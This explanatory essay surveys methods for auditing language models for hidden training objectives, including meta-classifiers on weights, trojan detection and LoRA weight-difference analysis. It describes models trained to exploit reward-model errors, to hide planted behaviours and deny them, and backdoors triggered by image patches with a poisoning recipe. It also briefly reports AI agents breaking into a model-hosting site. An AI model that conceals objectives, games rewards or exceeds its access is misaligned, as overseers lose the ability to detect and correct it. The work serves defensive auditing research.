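# Auditing a model for hidden training objectives with an external classifier

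## What a hidden training objective is and what an audit has to find

Auditing a model for hidden training objectives means examining a neural network to work out what somebody tuned it to do, when the record of the tuning is missing or nobody can vouch for it. Suppose a firm pays a contractor for a customer-service chatbot. The contractor takes a public language model, trains it further on its own data, and delivers the model as a file. The firm can run the model, and the answers look fine. But the firm wants to know whether the contractor tuned it only to answer refund questions politely or also to do something else, such as steer customers to one brand or drop its safeguards when a message contains a certain phrase. The contractor may be dishonest, or it may have bought its data elsewhere and know no more than the firm does. Asking for the data may not help much. Goel, Kim and colleagues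 (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that such datasets are often undisclosed or too large to work through.

### Data, behaviour and aim

The question "What did they tune it to do?" can have three meanings. It can be about the training run, meaning the texts, labels or rewards and the procedure that used them to change the model. What the run rewarded or optimised is the *training objective*. The question can also be about what the model now does, such as recommending a particular brand. Such a tendency is a *hidden behaviour* if the model does not disclose it or seldom shows it in ordinary use. Finally, the question can be about the aim the finished model pursues, its *learned objective*. Attributing an aim to a model means using one description to account for a range of its behaviours and to predict what it will do in situations that training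 never covered. This need not assume anything about an inner life.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a case in which all three differ. Chatbots are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they learn to give answers that score highly with a *reward model*, a second network that imitates human ratings. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. It also exploited the five errors it had not been trained to exploit, and new ones that the researchers introduced only at test time.

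The data here were documents about reward models and examples of their exploitation. The behaviour was a collection of odd habits, and the aim was a high score from reward models. Nothing else connects the habits, so their spread to the held-back errors is good evidence for the aim. An auditor who reports only that the model "adds chocolate to recipes" is correct but has missed the aim, which would help predict other odd habits. Tools can also find habits and miss the aim. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested an add-on that makes a model describe what it learned. On an open replication of this model, the add-on brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, but the model never stated that it was aiming for high reward-model scores.

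A model can also learn a different objective from the one it was trained on without anyone intending it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent played CoinRun, a simple platform game, and received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. An auditor with the complete training record would have concluded that the agent's objective was to collect the coin, and would have been wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and also found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to pick them up anywhere.

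### What fine-tuning changes

A neural network consists largely of matrices of numbers, called its *weights*, which stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers it computes while processing a particular input are its *activations*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, the *base model*, usually on a much smaller set of examples. It changes the weights and, through them, the activations. The *weight difference* is the tuned model's weights minus the base model's.

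Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts with model answers. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to each next token of the desired answer.

Preference optimisation starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. The older procedure fits a reward model to the pairs and then runs reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the marked answer relative to the other. The marks alone determine which answer in each pair the training favours. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026)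 swapped the marks in a public set of harmlessness preferences, which tunes a model towards the harmful answers without changing the texts.

Storing a changed copy of every matrix takes a lot of space, so many people use low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction BA, so the network computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the correction takes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. BA is the weight difference for that matrix, so a firm that receives a *LoRA adapter*, the file that holds B and A, has the trace of the fine-tuning already separated from the base model.

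Researchers can score an auditing method only on models whose hidden behaviours they already know. They therefore build *model organisms*, which the forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes as models trained to have unexpected behaviours and further trained not to reveal them. The largest set in common use comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Flaws that arise by accident may not resemble planted ones, and Paul expects them to be harder to find.

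### Detecting a change and identifying it

An auditor can ask whether a model has been changed (detection) or what the change was for (identification). Detection alone would not help the firm much, since all fine-tuning changes the weights, including the fine-tuning the firm paid for.

Paul shows that a classifier can detect that a model has been altered without being able to identify how. He made LoRA adapters for a small Llama model, some ordinary, some with inverted harmlessness preferences and some with inverted helpfulness preferences, and trained a simple classifier on numerical features of their weight differences. Using features from the query matrices, one of the two kinds of matrix he adapted, the classifier separated ordinary adapters from altered ones perfectly but could not tell the two inversions apart.

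The usual score for such a classifier is the *AUC*, which some papers write AUROC. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one: 1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0.0 is perfectly reversed. All three values turn up in Paul's experiment. Ordinary against altered gave 1.00, and the two inversions gave 0.50 on query features alone. The 0.00 came when he took a classifier trained on DPO adapters and applied it to adapters that he had made by another method, writing a direction straight into the weights without any training. The classifier scored every one of these as less suspicious than any DPO adapter. (They also left the model unable to produce coherent text, so the reversal may say more about a failed method than about weights in general.)

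AUCs from small tests may be unreliable. Paul compared the two inversions on only five test adapters. If three belonged to one class and two to the other, there were six pairs to rank, and his AUC of 0.83 for the value matrices, the other kind he adapted, means that five of the six were ranked correctly. The confidence interval for his AUC of 0.50 runs from 0 to 1. An AUC also applies only to the kind of case tested. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to detect lies in language models' replies. The networks averaged 0.99 on the type of lie in the training set and 0.67 on new types.

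An auditor also can't choose a threshold for flagging cases from the AUC alone. That choice requires the *false positive rate*, the share of cases with nothing hidden that the tool flags. Suppose a website screens 1,000 adapters, of which ten hide something, with a false positive rate of 5 percent. It will flag about 50 adapters that hide nothing and at most ten that hide something. Shenoy and colleagues met a version of this problem when they applied their add-on to two models that hide some of their abilities. The add-on reported such hiding in 33.0 percent of those models' responses, but also in 15.8 percent of responses from comparable models that hide no abilities. A single report is therefore weak evidence, and an auditor has to compare the rates over many responses.

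### What the auditor can get at

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into black-box (queries and answers only), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (everything inside the model, with the ability to fine-tune it) and outside-the-box (documentation, code, training data). For hidden objectives, it helps to divide access slightly differently because the base model matters so much.

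| The auditor has | This allows | This can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Sending prompts and reading answers | Behaviour behind a trigger that nobody tries |
| Activations | Reading the computation behind an answer | Whatever the chosen prompts do not set off |
| Weights | Inspection without running the model; further fine-tuning | Which features the tuning added |
| The base model as well | Computing the weight difference; comparing activations on the same prompt | Flaws that the base model already had |
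| Training data | Searching for the source of a behaviour | Effects that no single example displays |

The firm with the delivered file has the first three, and the fourth if the contractor names the public model truthfully. Outside auditors of the largest commercial models usually have less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access as often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and were not allowed to query the main model involved. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which argues for black-box access as the minimum, notes that even white-box access typically excludes the training data.

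How much an auditor gains from more access to a model depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues found that a model's internals hardly helped in estimating whether it treats two groups differently, because the outputs already contain the answer. Internals helped a great deal in detecting lies. With activations from one layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUC of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without activations gave 0.90. Activations from further layers added almost nothing. At first sight, a hidden objective seems more like a lie than a group difference, since the model's answers do not openly display it.

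An auditor who has the training data may still be unable to see what it taught the model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on number sequences written by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Someone reading that dataset would see only numbers. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the LoRA method of tuning. That would narrow the finding, but it would still matter to a firm that buys a LoRA adapter.

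### Why the tool should be external and trusted

The easiest audit is to ask the model. This sometimes works, but anyone who can train a behaviour into a model can also train the model to deny it. Before any training in concealment, the AuditBench models disclosed their behaviour on about 51 percent of test prompts if they had learned it from documents describing it, and on about 9 percent if they had learned it from sample conversations. After the more effective of two kinds of concealment training, the figures fell to about 2 and 1 percent. Anthropic's model also readily disclosed its interest in reward scores until the researchers trained it not to. After that training, it gave depth of flavour as its reason for adding chocolate.

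Auditors therefore have reason to want a tool that does not rely on the audited model's own reports. A tool is *external* if a separate system works out the verdict, and *trusted* if the auditor controls its training or can vouch for it. A classifier downloaded from an unknown source is external, but only as trustworthy as that source. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, show one way to get both properties. They train a language model to answer questions about the activations of a base model, then use it on fine-tuned versions without further training, so no suspect model is used to make the tool. Trust in the tool still has to be maintained. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuning such an oracle can leave it unable to detect particular concepts. An external tool also still takes its input from the audited model, and how much that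 matters depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who the adversary is and what they can change and know.

Researchers have taken four approaches to the problem. Paul trains a *meta-classifier* on many networks of known purpose, then uses it to label a new one. Others use a second language model that takes the network's activations (an *activation oracle*) or adapter weights (*LoRAcles*) as input and generates answers in words. Goel et al. and Shenoy et al. have the audited model describe itself, using an *introspection adapter* that the auditor trains. This makes the audit less external, because the description still comes from the audited model. The fourth approach is to investigate behaviour and data, either with human teams, as in Anthropic's 2025 blind auditing game, or with an *investigator agent*, a language model that queries the audited model over many steps using a set of tools.

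Advocates of the different auditing approaches disagree about which one finds more when all are tested on the same models. It is also unclear what a successful tool detects, since a classifier that has learned to recognise a dataset or a training method can score as well as one that recognises an objective. A method that does well on both counts may still fail if the people who trained the model expect the audit and prepare for it.

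## The case for a classifier trained on networks of known purpose

To find out what a network was tuned to do, an auditor could identify what its internal units respond to and work out how their connections produce an answer, but this takes a lot of skilled work for each network. Supporters of meta-classifiers think an auditor can often skip this work, because training towards a given purpose leaves regularities in a network's weights and answers that a classifier can learn to recognise from labelled examples. A spam filter similarly learns from emails that people have marked as spam, without anyone having to write down what makes a message spam.

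*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) proposes training one network to map the weights of another to a description of what it does. Atkinson argues that this should be possible because a network's weights and architecture (the arrangement of its layers and units) fully determine its behaviour on every possible input, and neural networks can approximate almost any function. Atkinson adds that weights, unlike activations, do not depend on the choice of inputs. This matters for audits because weights may therefore reveal behaviour that only a rare combination of features triggers. The forum post *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* defends the same idea as "fighting fire with fire". It describes a model trained to translate the weights of transformers (the type of network behind language models) back into the program code from which a compiler had produced them.

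This argument shows that the information is in the weights. Whether a classifier can extract it from a practical number of examples is an empirical question, and work before 2025 tested this on small networks, mostly image classifiers.

### The procedure

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe the general method, *meta neural analysis*, for a property that a network either has or lacks:

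1. Train m networks f₁ … fₘ, some with the property and some without, and give each a label bᵢ (1 or 0). These are the *shadow models*.
2. Turn each network into a list of numbers F(fᵢ), its features. They can come from its weights or from its answers to chosen inputs, called *queries*.
3. Train a meta-classifier on the pairs (F(fᵢ), bᵢ), as one would train an ordinary classifier on pairs of images and labels.
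4. Compute the same features for the unknown network and feed them to the meta-classifier, which returns a score.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. An auditor checks networks that recognise handwritten digits. Some suppliers may have planted a *trojan* (also called a *backdoor*), which makes a network answer "7" whenever a small white square, the *trigger*, appears in the image, without changing its ordinary answers. The auditor trains three clean networks and three with a trojan, shows each one two images of random noise, and records the probability it assigns to "7".

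| Network | Label | "7" on query A | "7" on query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (clean) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 (clean) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0 (clean) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 (trojan) | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 (trojan) | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1 (trojan) | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Query B is useless, but query A separates the groups. If a is the answer to query A, training might produce the rule

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(30a − 6.3)),

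which equals 0.5 at a = 0.21, halfway across the gap between the groups. An unknown network with a = 0.31 scores 0.95, and the auditor flags it without knowing the trigger or where in the network the trojan sits. Now suppose another supplier's trojan produces the answer "3". That network might have a = 0.12 and score 0.06, which is lower than clean network 2. The classifier has learned to recognise trojans that favour "7", because its training set contained no others.

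Any meta-classifier of this kind has the same limit. It can have more than two labels, but it can only return labels from its training set, so the auditor has to decide in advance which purposes to check for.

### Detecting trojans with ten queries

Xu and colleagues wanted a detector that would work on many kinds of trojans. Their auditor could only send inputs to a network and see the probabilities it returned. They gave the auditor 2 percent of a standard training set and the attacker 50 percent. For each task, the auditor trained 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 with trojans.

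To make the trojans varied, they drew each one at random from a general recipe, a step they call *jumbo learning*. The recipe turns a clean training example x into a poisoned one:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx), with the new label yₜ.

The mask m marks where the trigger goes, t is its pattern, and α is its transparency. The pattern replaces or mixes with the image inside the mask and leaves the rest unchanged. A small mask with α = 0 gives an opaque patch, while a mask covering the whole image with α around 0.9 gives a faint overlay. The label yₜ is the answer the attacker wants. For every shadow model, the procedure picks new values for all of these and poisons between 5 and 50 percent of the training examples.

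The auditor also does not have to guess which queries will be informative. The procedure starts with ten inputs of random noise and feeds them to every shadow model. With ten possible classes, each model's answers form a list of 100 numbers, and a small two-layer network turns the list into a score. Every step from query to score is differentiable, so the auditor can calculate how a slight change in each pixel of a query would change the meta-classifier's error. Training then adjusts the queries X and the meta-classifier's weights θ together, to minimise

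Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ),

where Rᵢ(X) is the list of answers from shadow model i and L is the penalty for a wrong score. The calculation requires the weights of the shadow models, which the auditor has, but not those of the audited network.

The average AUC was above 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack, covering images, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. The lowest was 0.89, for the reviews. The shadow models were poor at their own tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the clean ones got 39 percent right, against 61 percent for the clean networks under test. The meta-classifier trained on them still worked on the more accurate networks. Labelled examples of trojans made a large difference on most tasks. When Xu and colleagues trained on clean networks alone and flagged anything unusual, the method did well on electricity records but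 scored 0.62 on one of the digit tests and no better than guessing on the other.

They then tested the detector on cases that its training had not covered:

| New in the test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Trigger shapes such as a heart or a watermark | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Trojans that shift every label to the next class | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Trojans planted without poisoning the training data | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Shadow models trained on similar but different data | 0.83 to 1.00 |
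| An architecture that no shadow model had | 0.81 to 0.90 |

These are good results, though the last row rests on only 32 test networks per architecture. The test cases are also fairly similar to the training cases, since in all of them a trigger makes a classifier give a wrong label. *On the Limitation of Backdoor Detection Methods* (Pichler et al., 2023) proves that no detector can find every possible backdoor, except where the data can take very few different values. The jumbo recipe is itself a broad assumption about the attack, so Xu and colleagues go too far in saying that their detector makes none. The trojans were also strongly implanted, and the attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew the detector's weights and queries could always evade the basic version.

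Text was also difficult because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted slightly. For the film reviews, the researchers instead tuned the numerical vectors into which the network converts words and fed those in directly. This requires access to part of the network's internals, so the method is no longer a pure black-box test.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri et al. (2020) took a similar approach, feeding a fixed set of patterns to thousands of image networks and classifying the outputs. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a variant by Huang and colleagues that uses the single-pixel changes that most affect a network's labels as features.

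### What weights record about a training run

Trojans are a special case because someone inserts them deliberately. If training in general leaves regularities, a classifier should also be able to recover ordinary facts about a training run. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) tested this on 16,000 small image networks in *Classifying the classifier*. They picked each run's settings at random, including the dataset (one of five), the method for drawing the starting weights (the *initialisation*), and the rule that turns errors into weight updates (the *optimiser*). They saved each network's weights at 20 points during training and discarded the networks that failed to learn.

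For networks of one fixed architecture, with 92,868 weights each, a deep meta-classifier predicted five of six settings fairly accurately, all except the batch size (the number of examples per update). A linear classifier came close using only 480 summary statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of each type of weight in each layer. The most useful statistics for identifying the dataset came from the first layer, whose filters pick out edges, and the researchers link them to the strength of edges in the training images. Other meta-classifiers performed well on networks of varying architecture when given only 5,000 consecutive weights, on average about 5 percent of a network, so information about the training run must be spread widely through the weights.

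This is encouraging for an auditor, but Eilertsen and colleagues also found that the initialisation, the optimiser and the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) were in general easier to recognise than the dataset. These settings are unrelated to the network's purpose. If an auditor trained all the clean networks with one optimiser and all the suspicious ones with another, a meta-classifier could get a perfect score by recognising the optimiser. The auditor therefore has to vary such settings in the same way in both groups.

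### The problem of reordered units

Raw weights are an awkward input because many different sets of weights describe the same function. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ g(W₁x), where g acts on each hidden unit separately. Swap two hidden units, and swap their incoming and outgoing weights with them. The file now contains the numbers in a different order, but the network gives the same answer to every input. In general, for any matrix P that reorders the units,

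W₂Pᵀ g(PW₁x) = W₂ g(W₁x).

A layer of ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each further layer multiplies that number. Two networks trained in the same way from different random starts will usually have their units in different orders, so a classifier that compares their weights position by position is comparing unrelated units. Eilertsen and colleagues note that two networks with the same training settings can be further apart in weight space than two with different settings.

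An auditor can avoid the problem by using answers to queries, as Xu and colleagues do, since reordering does not change the answers. Means and percentiles over a layer's weights do not depend on the order either. The auditor can also sort the weights before comparing them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) found that sorting mattered for a simple linear detector when the networks had started from random weights.

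Atkinson describes three ways to keep the order of a network's units from affecting a meta-classifier that takes the weights as input. The first is to treat the network as a graph, with units as nodes and weights as connections. The nodes of a graph have no order, but meta-classifiers of this kind are slow and use a lot of memory. The second is to build layers that respond in the same way however the units are ordered, much as image networks respond to an object wherever it appears. This is more efficient, but researchers usually have to redesign the layers for each new architecture. The third and simplest is to add reordered copies of each network to the training set, with the same label, so that the meta-classifier learns to ignore the order.

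### Detecting backdoors and purposes from weights

*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) applied a meta-classifier directly to network weights. The classifier was trained on about 4,000 clean and backdoored image networks for CIFAR-10, and it distinguished the two with more than 99 percent accuracy when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers. The paper reports only "some success" on triggers from outside that distribution, so the 99 percent figure is weak evidence that the method would catch an attacker who uses a new kind of trigger. *MLDS* (2021) had already reported high accuracy with much simpler classifiers on another collection, using 800 networks per class. This result held for four of five kinds of network, and the paper leaves the fifth for further study.

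All of these experiments test whether a backdoor is present. Atkinson's comes closer to testing what a network is for. He took SqueezeNet, an image network with 1.2 million weights, reset the last 400,000 of them, and retrained it to pick out one of 1,000 classes of object from the rest. He did this 60,000 times, then trained a transformer with 400 million weights to identify the chosen class from the retrained weights alone. At first, the correct class was among the transformer's ten best guesses for 47 percent of networks. Adding up to 400 reordered copies of each original raised that to 86.2 percent, and the first guess was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing.

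So a meta-classifier can identify a network's purpose from a long list, at least for small networks that share a starting point. It did much worse when Atkinson retrained some networks to recognise two classes. Its ten best guesses included at least one of the two in 56 percent of cases, but both in only 8.1 percent. A delivered chatbot with a secret brand preference also has two purposes, one of which the auditor already knows.

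He also tested what the meta-classifier was relying on. He moved units around without moving all of their connections, which wrecks a network's behaviour but leaves the statistics of its weights almost unchanged. Scrambling one layer this way lowered the meta-classifier's accuracy but left it far above chance, and scrambling more layers lowered it further. The meta-classifier was evidently using something between simple statistics and a full account of the network's behaviour.

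### The cost of labelled networks

The main objection is that the method needs a large collection of labelled networks, and a new collection for each kind of network audited. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) makes this criticism of Xu et al. and Kolouri et al., and adds that a meta-classifier made for CIFAR-10 cannot classify a network trained on handwritten digits. For the digit task, training 4,096 shadow models at 12 seconds each, plus the meta-classifier, took about 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a network then took under 3 milliseconds, so the method suits a site that screens many similar networks better than a firm with one. Fewer shadow models may be enough, since Xu et al. still got good results with 128 of each kind. But Atkinson needed more than 100,000 examples to perform well on the seemingly trivial problem of telling apart two types of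 text-processing network with 5,000 weights each.

Nobody could train thousands of large language models from scratch for an audit. Atkinson observed in 2024 that every paper so far had applied a medium-sized meta-classifier to small or tiny networks, and that nobody knew whether a meta-classifier would work on networks larger than itself.

An auditor rarely needs to train networks from scratch. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the auditor can fine-tune the same base model many times for different purposes and store each result as a LoRA adapter. With the rank-8 adapters from the earlier example, a collection as large as Xu and colleagues' (4,096) would take up only as much space as 16 full copies of the original matrix. Training also takes less compute, although each run still has to pass its examples through the whole base model. Adapters also reduce the reordering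 problem, because all of them modify the same units in the same base model. The two thin matrices in an adapter can still vary without changing their product, since (BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible G. Paul's classifier for inverted preferences relies on such a collection.

I think this reply largely succeeds on cost, provided that the auditor knows the base model. It does less about the labels.

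Atkinson points out that reliable labels are hard to find. In practice, researchers train a property into a network and assume it is there, so the label records the training objective. If the network learned something else, as the CoinRun agent did, the label is wrong and the meta-classifier learns the error. The Cambridge dissertation *Pre-training meta-models for interpretability* tries to reduce the need for labels by first training a meta-classifier on unlabelled networks. The meta-classifier then predicts facts the experimenter can be sure of, such as which class of examples was missing from a network's training data, but an auditor can't be as sure of a network's aim.

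## Identifying a language model's fine-tuning objective from its weight changes

Paul tested whether a simple classifier can identify a model's fine-tuning objective from the change in its weights. He made 38 rank-8 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model with about three billion weights. Each adapter changes the query and value matrices in all 28 layers. These matrices are part of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different tokens. Queries help determine which tokens matter to each other, and values carry the information passed between them.

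| Group | Method | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers in a public preference dataset | 10 |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO with the harmlessness marks swapped | 8 |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO with the helpfulness marks swapped | 6 |
| Steered | A direction written into the weights without training | 10 |
| Left over from a pilot | DPO | 4 |

The two DPO groups differ only in which part of the preference data he inverted. Each run used 200 pairs of answers and lasted 50 to 2,000 updates of eight pairs each, or 2 to 80 passes through the data. He fixed his hypotheses and success criteria before creating the adapters, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

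### Size, shape and direction

A classifier can't do much with millions of raw numbers and a few dozen examples, so the first step is to summarise each weight difference. The standard tool is the *singular value decomposition*, which splits a matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each piece measures how far the input points in the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a strength σᵢ, and adds that amount of the direction uᵢ to the output. The strengths are the *singular values*, listed from largest to smallest. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight of them per matrix. Paul computes several summaries from them:

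- The *Frobenius norm*, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), measures the overall size of the change.
- The *spectral norm*, σ₁, is the strength of the largest piece.
- The *stable rank*, (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)/σ₁², shows roughly how many directions share the change.
- The *singular-value entropy* is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. It is high when the strengths are even.
- The *effective rank*, e^H, turns the entropy back into a number of directions.

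Suppose one adapter changes a matrix with singular values (4, 1, 1) and another with (√6, √6, √6).

| Feature | (4, 1, 1) | (√6, √6, √6) |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| Spectral norm | 4 | 2.45 |
| Stable rank | 1.125 | 3 |
| Entropy | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Effective rank | 2.38 | 3 |

The squared singular values add up to 18 in both cases, so the two changes have the same Frobenius norm. Their stable ranks differ because one change is mostly in a single direction while the other is spread evenly over three. Their spectral norms differ too, but the spectral norm also rises with longer training. Multiplying every singular value by ten does not change the last three rows of the table.

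In a pilot with six DPO adapters, size features correlated almost perfectly with the length of training and gave an AUC of 0.275 for distinguishing the two objectives. Shape features gave an AUC of 1.00.

Two weight changes can also have identical singular values and still push a layer's output in different directions. Paul therefore averaged the healthy training adapters into one and measured the cosine between its leading output directions and those of every other adapter. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the final classifier, these direction features had coefficients ten times as large on average as the shape features and thirty times as large as the size features. Coefficients can only be compared fairly if all features are on the same scale, and Paul does not report rescaling them. Still, a later study of image adapters also found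 direction more informative than size.

Working from the product BA, as Paul does, avoids the ambiguity in B and A, the two thin matrices that store an adapter. This ambiguity can make predictions much less accurate. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of network on the stored matrices of image adapters to predict which facial features appeared in the adapters' training pictures. These networks got AUCs of 0.49 to 0.61, while a network that first converted each adapter to its singular values and directions got 0.90.

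The conversion is also cheap. Any thin matrix can be written as B = Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular and of length one and R_B is a small square matrix. Doing the same with Aᵀ gives

ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

Multiplying a vector by Q_B or Q_A does not change its length, so the small matrix in the middle has the same singular values as ΔW. For a rank-8 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the small matrix has 64 entries, while ΔW has 16.8 million. In Han and colleagues' timing test, this shortcut took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct method.

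### What the classifier could tell apart

Paul trained a logistic regression on about 70 percent of the adapters and tested it on the rest. This type of classifier adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The trained classifier separated healthy adapters from all the others without error. It also got an AUC of 1.00 for every pair of groups, including the two DPO groups that differ only in their data.

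Its scores also rose with the number of training updates. The *rank correlation* between the two was 0.98 for inverted harmlessness and 1.00 for inverted helpfulness, where 1 means that two lists put items in the same order, 0 that the orders are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite.

The query matrices or the value matrices alone were enough to detect that an adapter was not healthy, but separating the two DPO objectives perfectly required both. The value matrices alone did better at this than the query matrices alone (0.83 against 0.50), so Paul concludes that value weights reflect what changed, while query weights reflect only that something did. This seems premature because the samples were small and the pattern may not hold in a larger one. It already differed in his earlier pilot, where the value matrices performed at chance even at telling healthy adapters from DPO ones, a task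 they later did perfectly.

Paul's most convincing result came from *principal component analysis*, which needs no labels or trained classifier. It finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. He applied it to the full weight differences of the DPO adapters, about 352 million numbers each. The first line accounted for 20.6 percent of the variation and separated the two objectives perfectly. It was unrelated to the length of training, which showed up on the second line. He had expected training length to show up on the first line and the objective on the second.

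The paper gives two counts of the adapters in this analysis. The count is 14 in the method section, with eight in one DPO group and six in the other, but 18 in the results section. The reported p-values fit 18, so Paul apparently included the four pilot adapters, although he says elsewhere that the primary analyses exclude them. The discrepancy probably matters little to the result, because even with 14 adapters, a random ordering would perfectly separate groups of eight and six only about once in 1,500 tries.

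### Other explanations for the perfect scores

The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the harmful ones from DPO or steering. A classifier that had learned to recognise DPO rather than harm would have separated the healthy adapters from the DPO ones just as well. DPO adapters trained with the preference labels unchanged would have shown which of the two the classifier had learned, but Paul did not make any.

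The reversed ranking of the steered adapters, with its AUC of 0.00, fits this suspicion, since a DPO detector would also rank them below the DPO adapters. Paul attributes the reversal to geometry. DPO builds up its change over many small updates in many directions, while his steering method inserts essentially one direction per matrix, with a stable rank near 1. Both explanations may be true. The ranking compares the steered adapters only with the DPO adapters, so it doesn't show whether they would have passed as healthy. Steering also broke the models, so nobody knows whether a working alternative to DPO would give the same reversal. Paul concludes that an auditor can rely on a DPO-trained monitor only for DPO adapters. He proposes a separate classifier for each known training method, plus an alarm for adapters that resemble none of them.

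The comparison between the two DPO objectives avoids the problem of mixed training methods, but it has only five test adapters, split three to two, so a random ranking would be perfect one time in ten. The principal component analysis makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show how the groups differ.

One candidate is the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. Paul reports that all the DPO adapters used seed 42, while the healthy ones used varied seeds. If the seed also determined the choice and order of the 200 answer pairs, then adapters in the same group are nearly snapshots of one training run at different points. A test adapter with 600 updates would closely resemble adapters with 300 and 1,000 updates in the classifier's training set, so the classifier could label it just by matching it to that run.

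The two groups also differ in the subject matter of their training texts, since harmlessness data contain many dangerous requests and helpfulness data contain mostly ordinary ones. The experiment can't show whether the weight changes reflect this difference or the difference in what the training rewarded.

Scores are lower on harder tests. Han and colleagues also trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size and family as Paul's, on texts that expressed particular emotions, then tried to recover the emotions from the weights. Their best method had an AUC of 0.61, and the others were close to 0.50. The two experiments differ in many ways, and picking out emotions from a long list requires finer distinctions than Paul's tasks did. But the comparison supports his remark that his tasks may have been too easy. Han and colleagues were much better at predicting how well an adapter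 performs, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points for adapters trained on a set of school science questions.

Paul lists further limits. He used one base model, all the flaws were deliberate, and no adapter combined two objectives. He also examined only two kinds of matrix, although some known ways of removing a model's safeguards alter other kinds.

### From weight changes to harmful answers

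Even a correct label for the training objective does not show that the model behaves badly. Paul therefore gave the adapted models 330 harmful requests from a public test set and had a small safety classifier, Llama Guard, judge the answers. Models with healthy adapters complied with 11.2 percent of the requests on average, compared with 26.6 percent for models with inverted harmlessness. Compliance rose with the length of training and levelled off after 1,000 updates. Inverted helpfulness raised the rate to only 15.3 percent, which Paul attributes to the test measuring harm rather than unhelpfulness.

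Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and the rate of compliance was 0.72. This mostly reflects the difference between healthy and DPO adapters rather than a graded relationship between score and harm, so it is open to the same doubts as that comparison. Nearly all the scores were close to 0.001 or 0.999. Healthy adapters had the low scores and both DPO groups had the high ones, even though only one DPO group was much more harmful.

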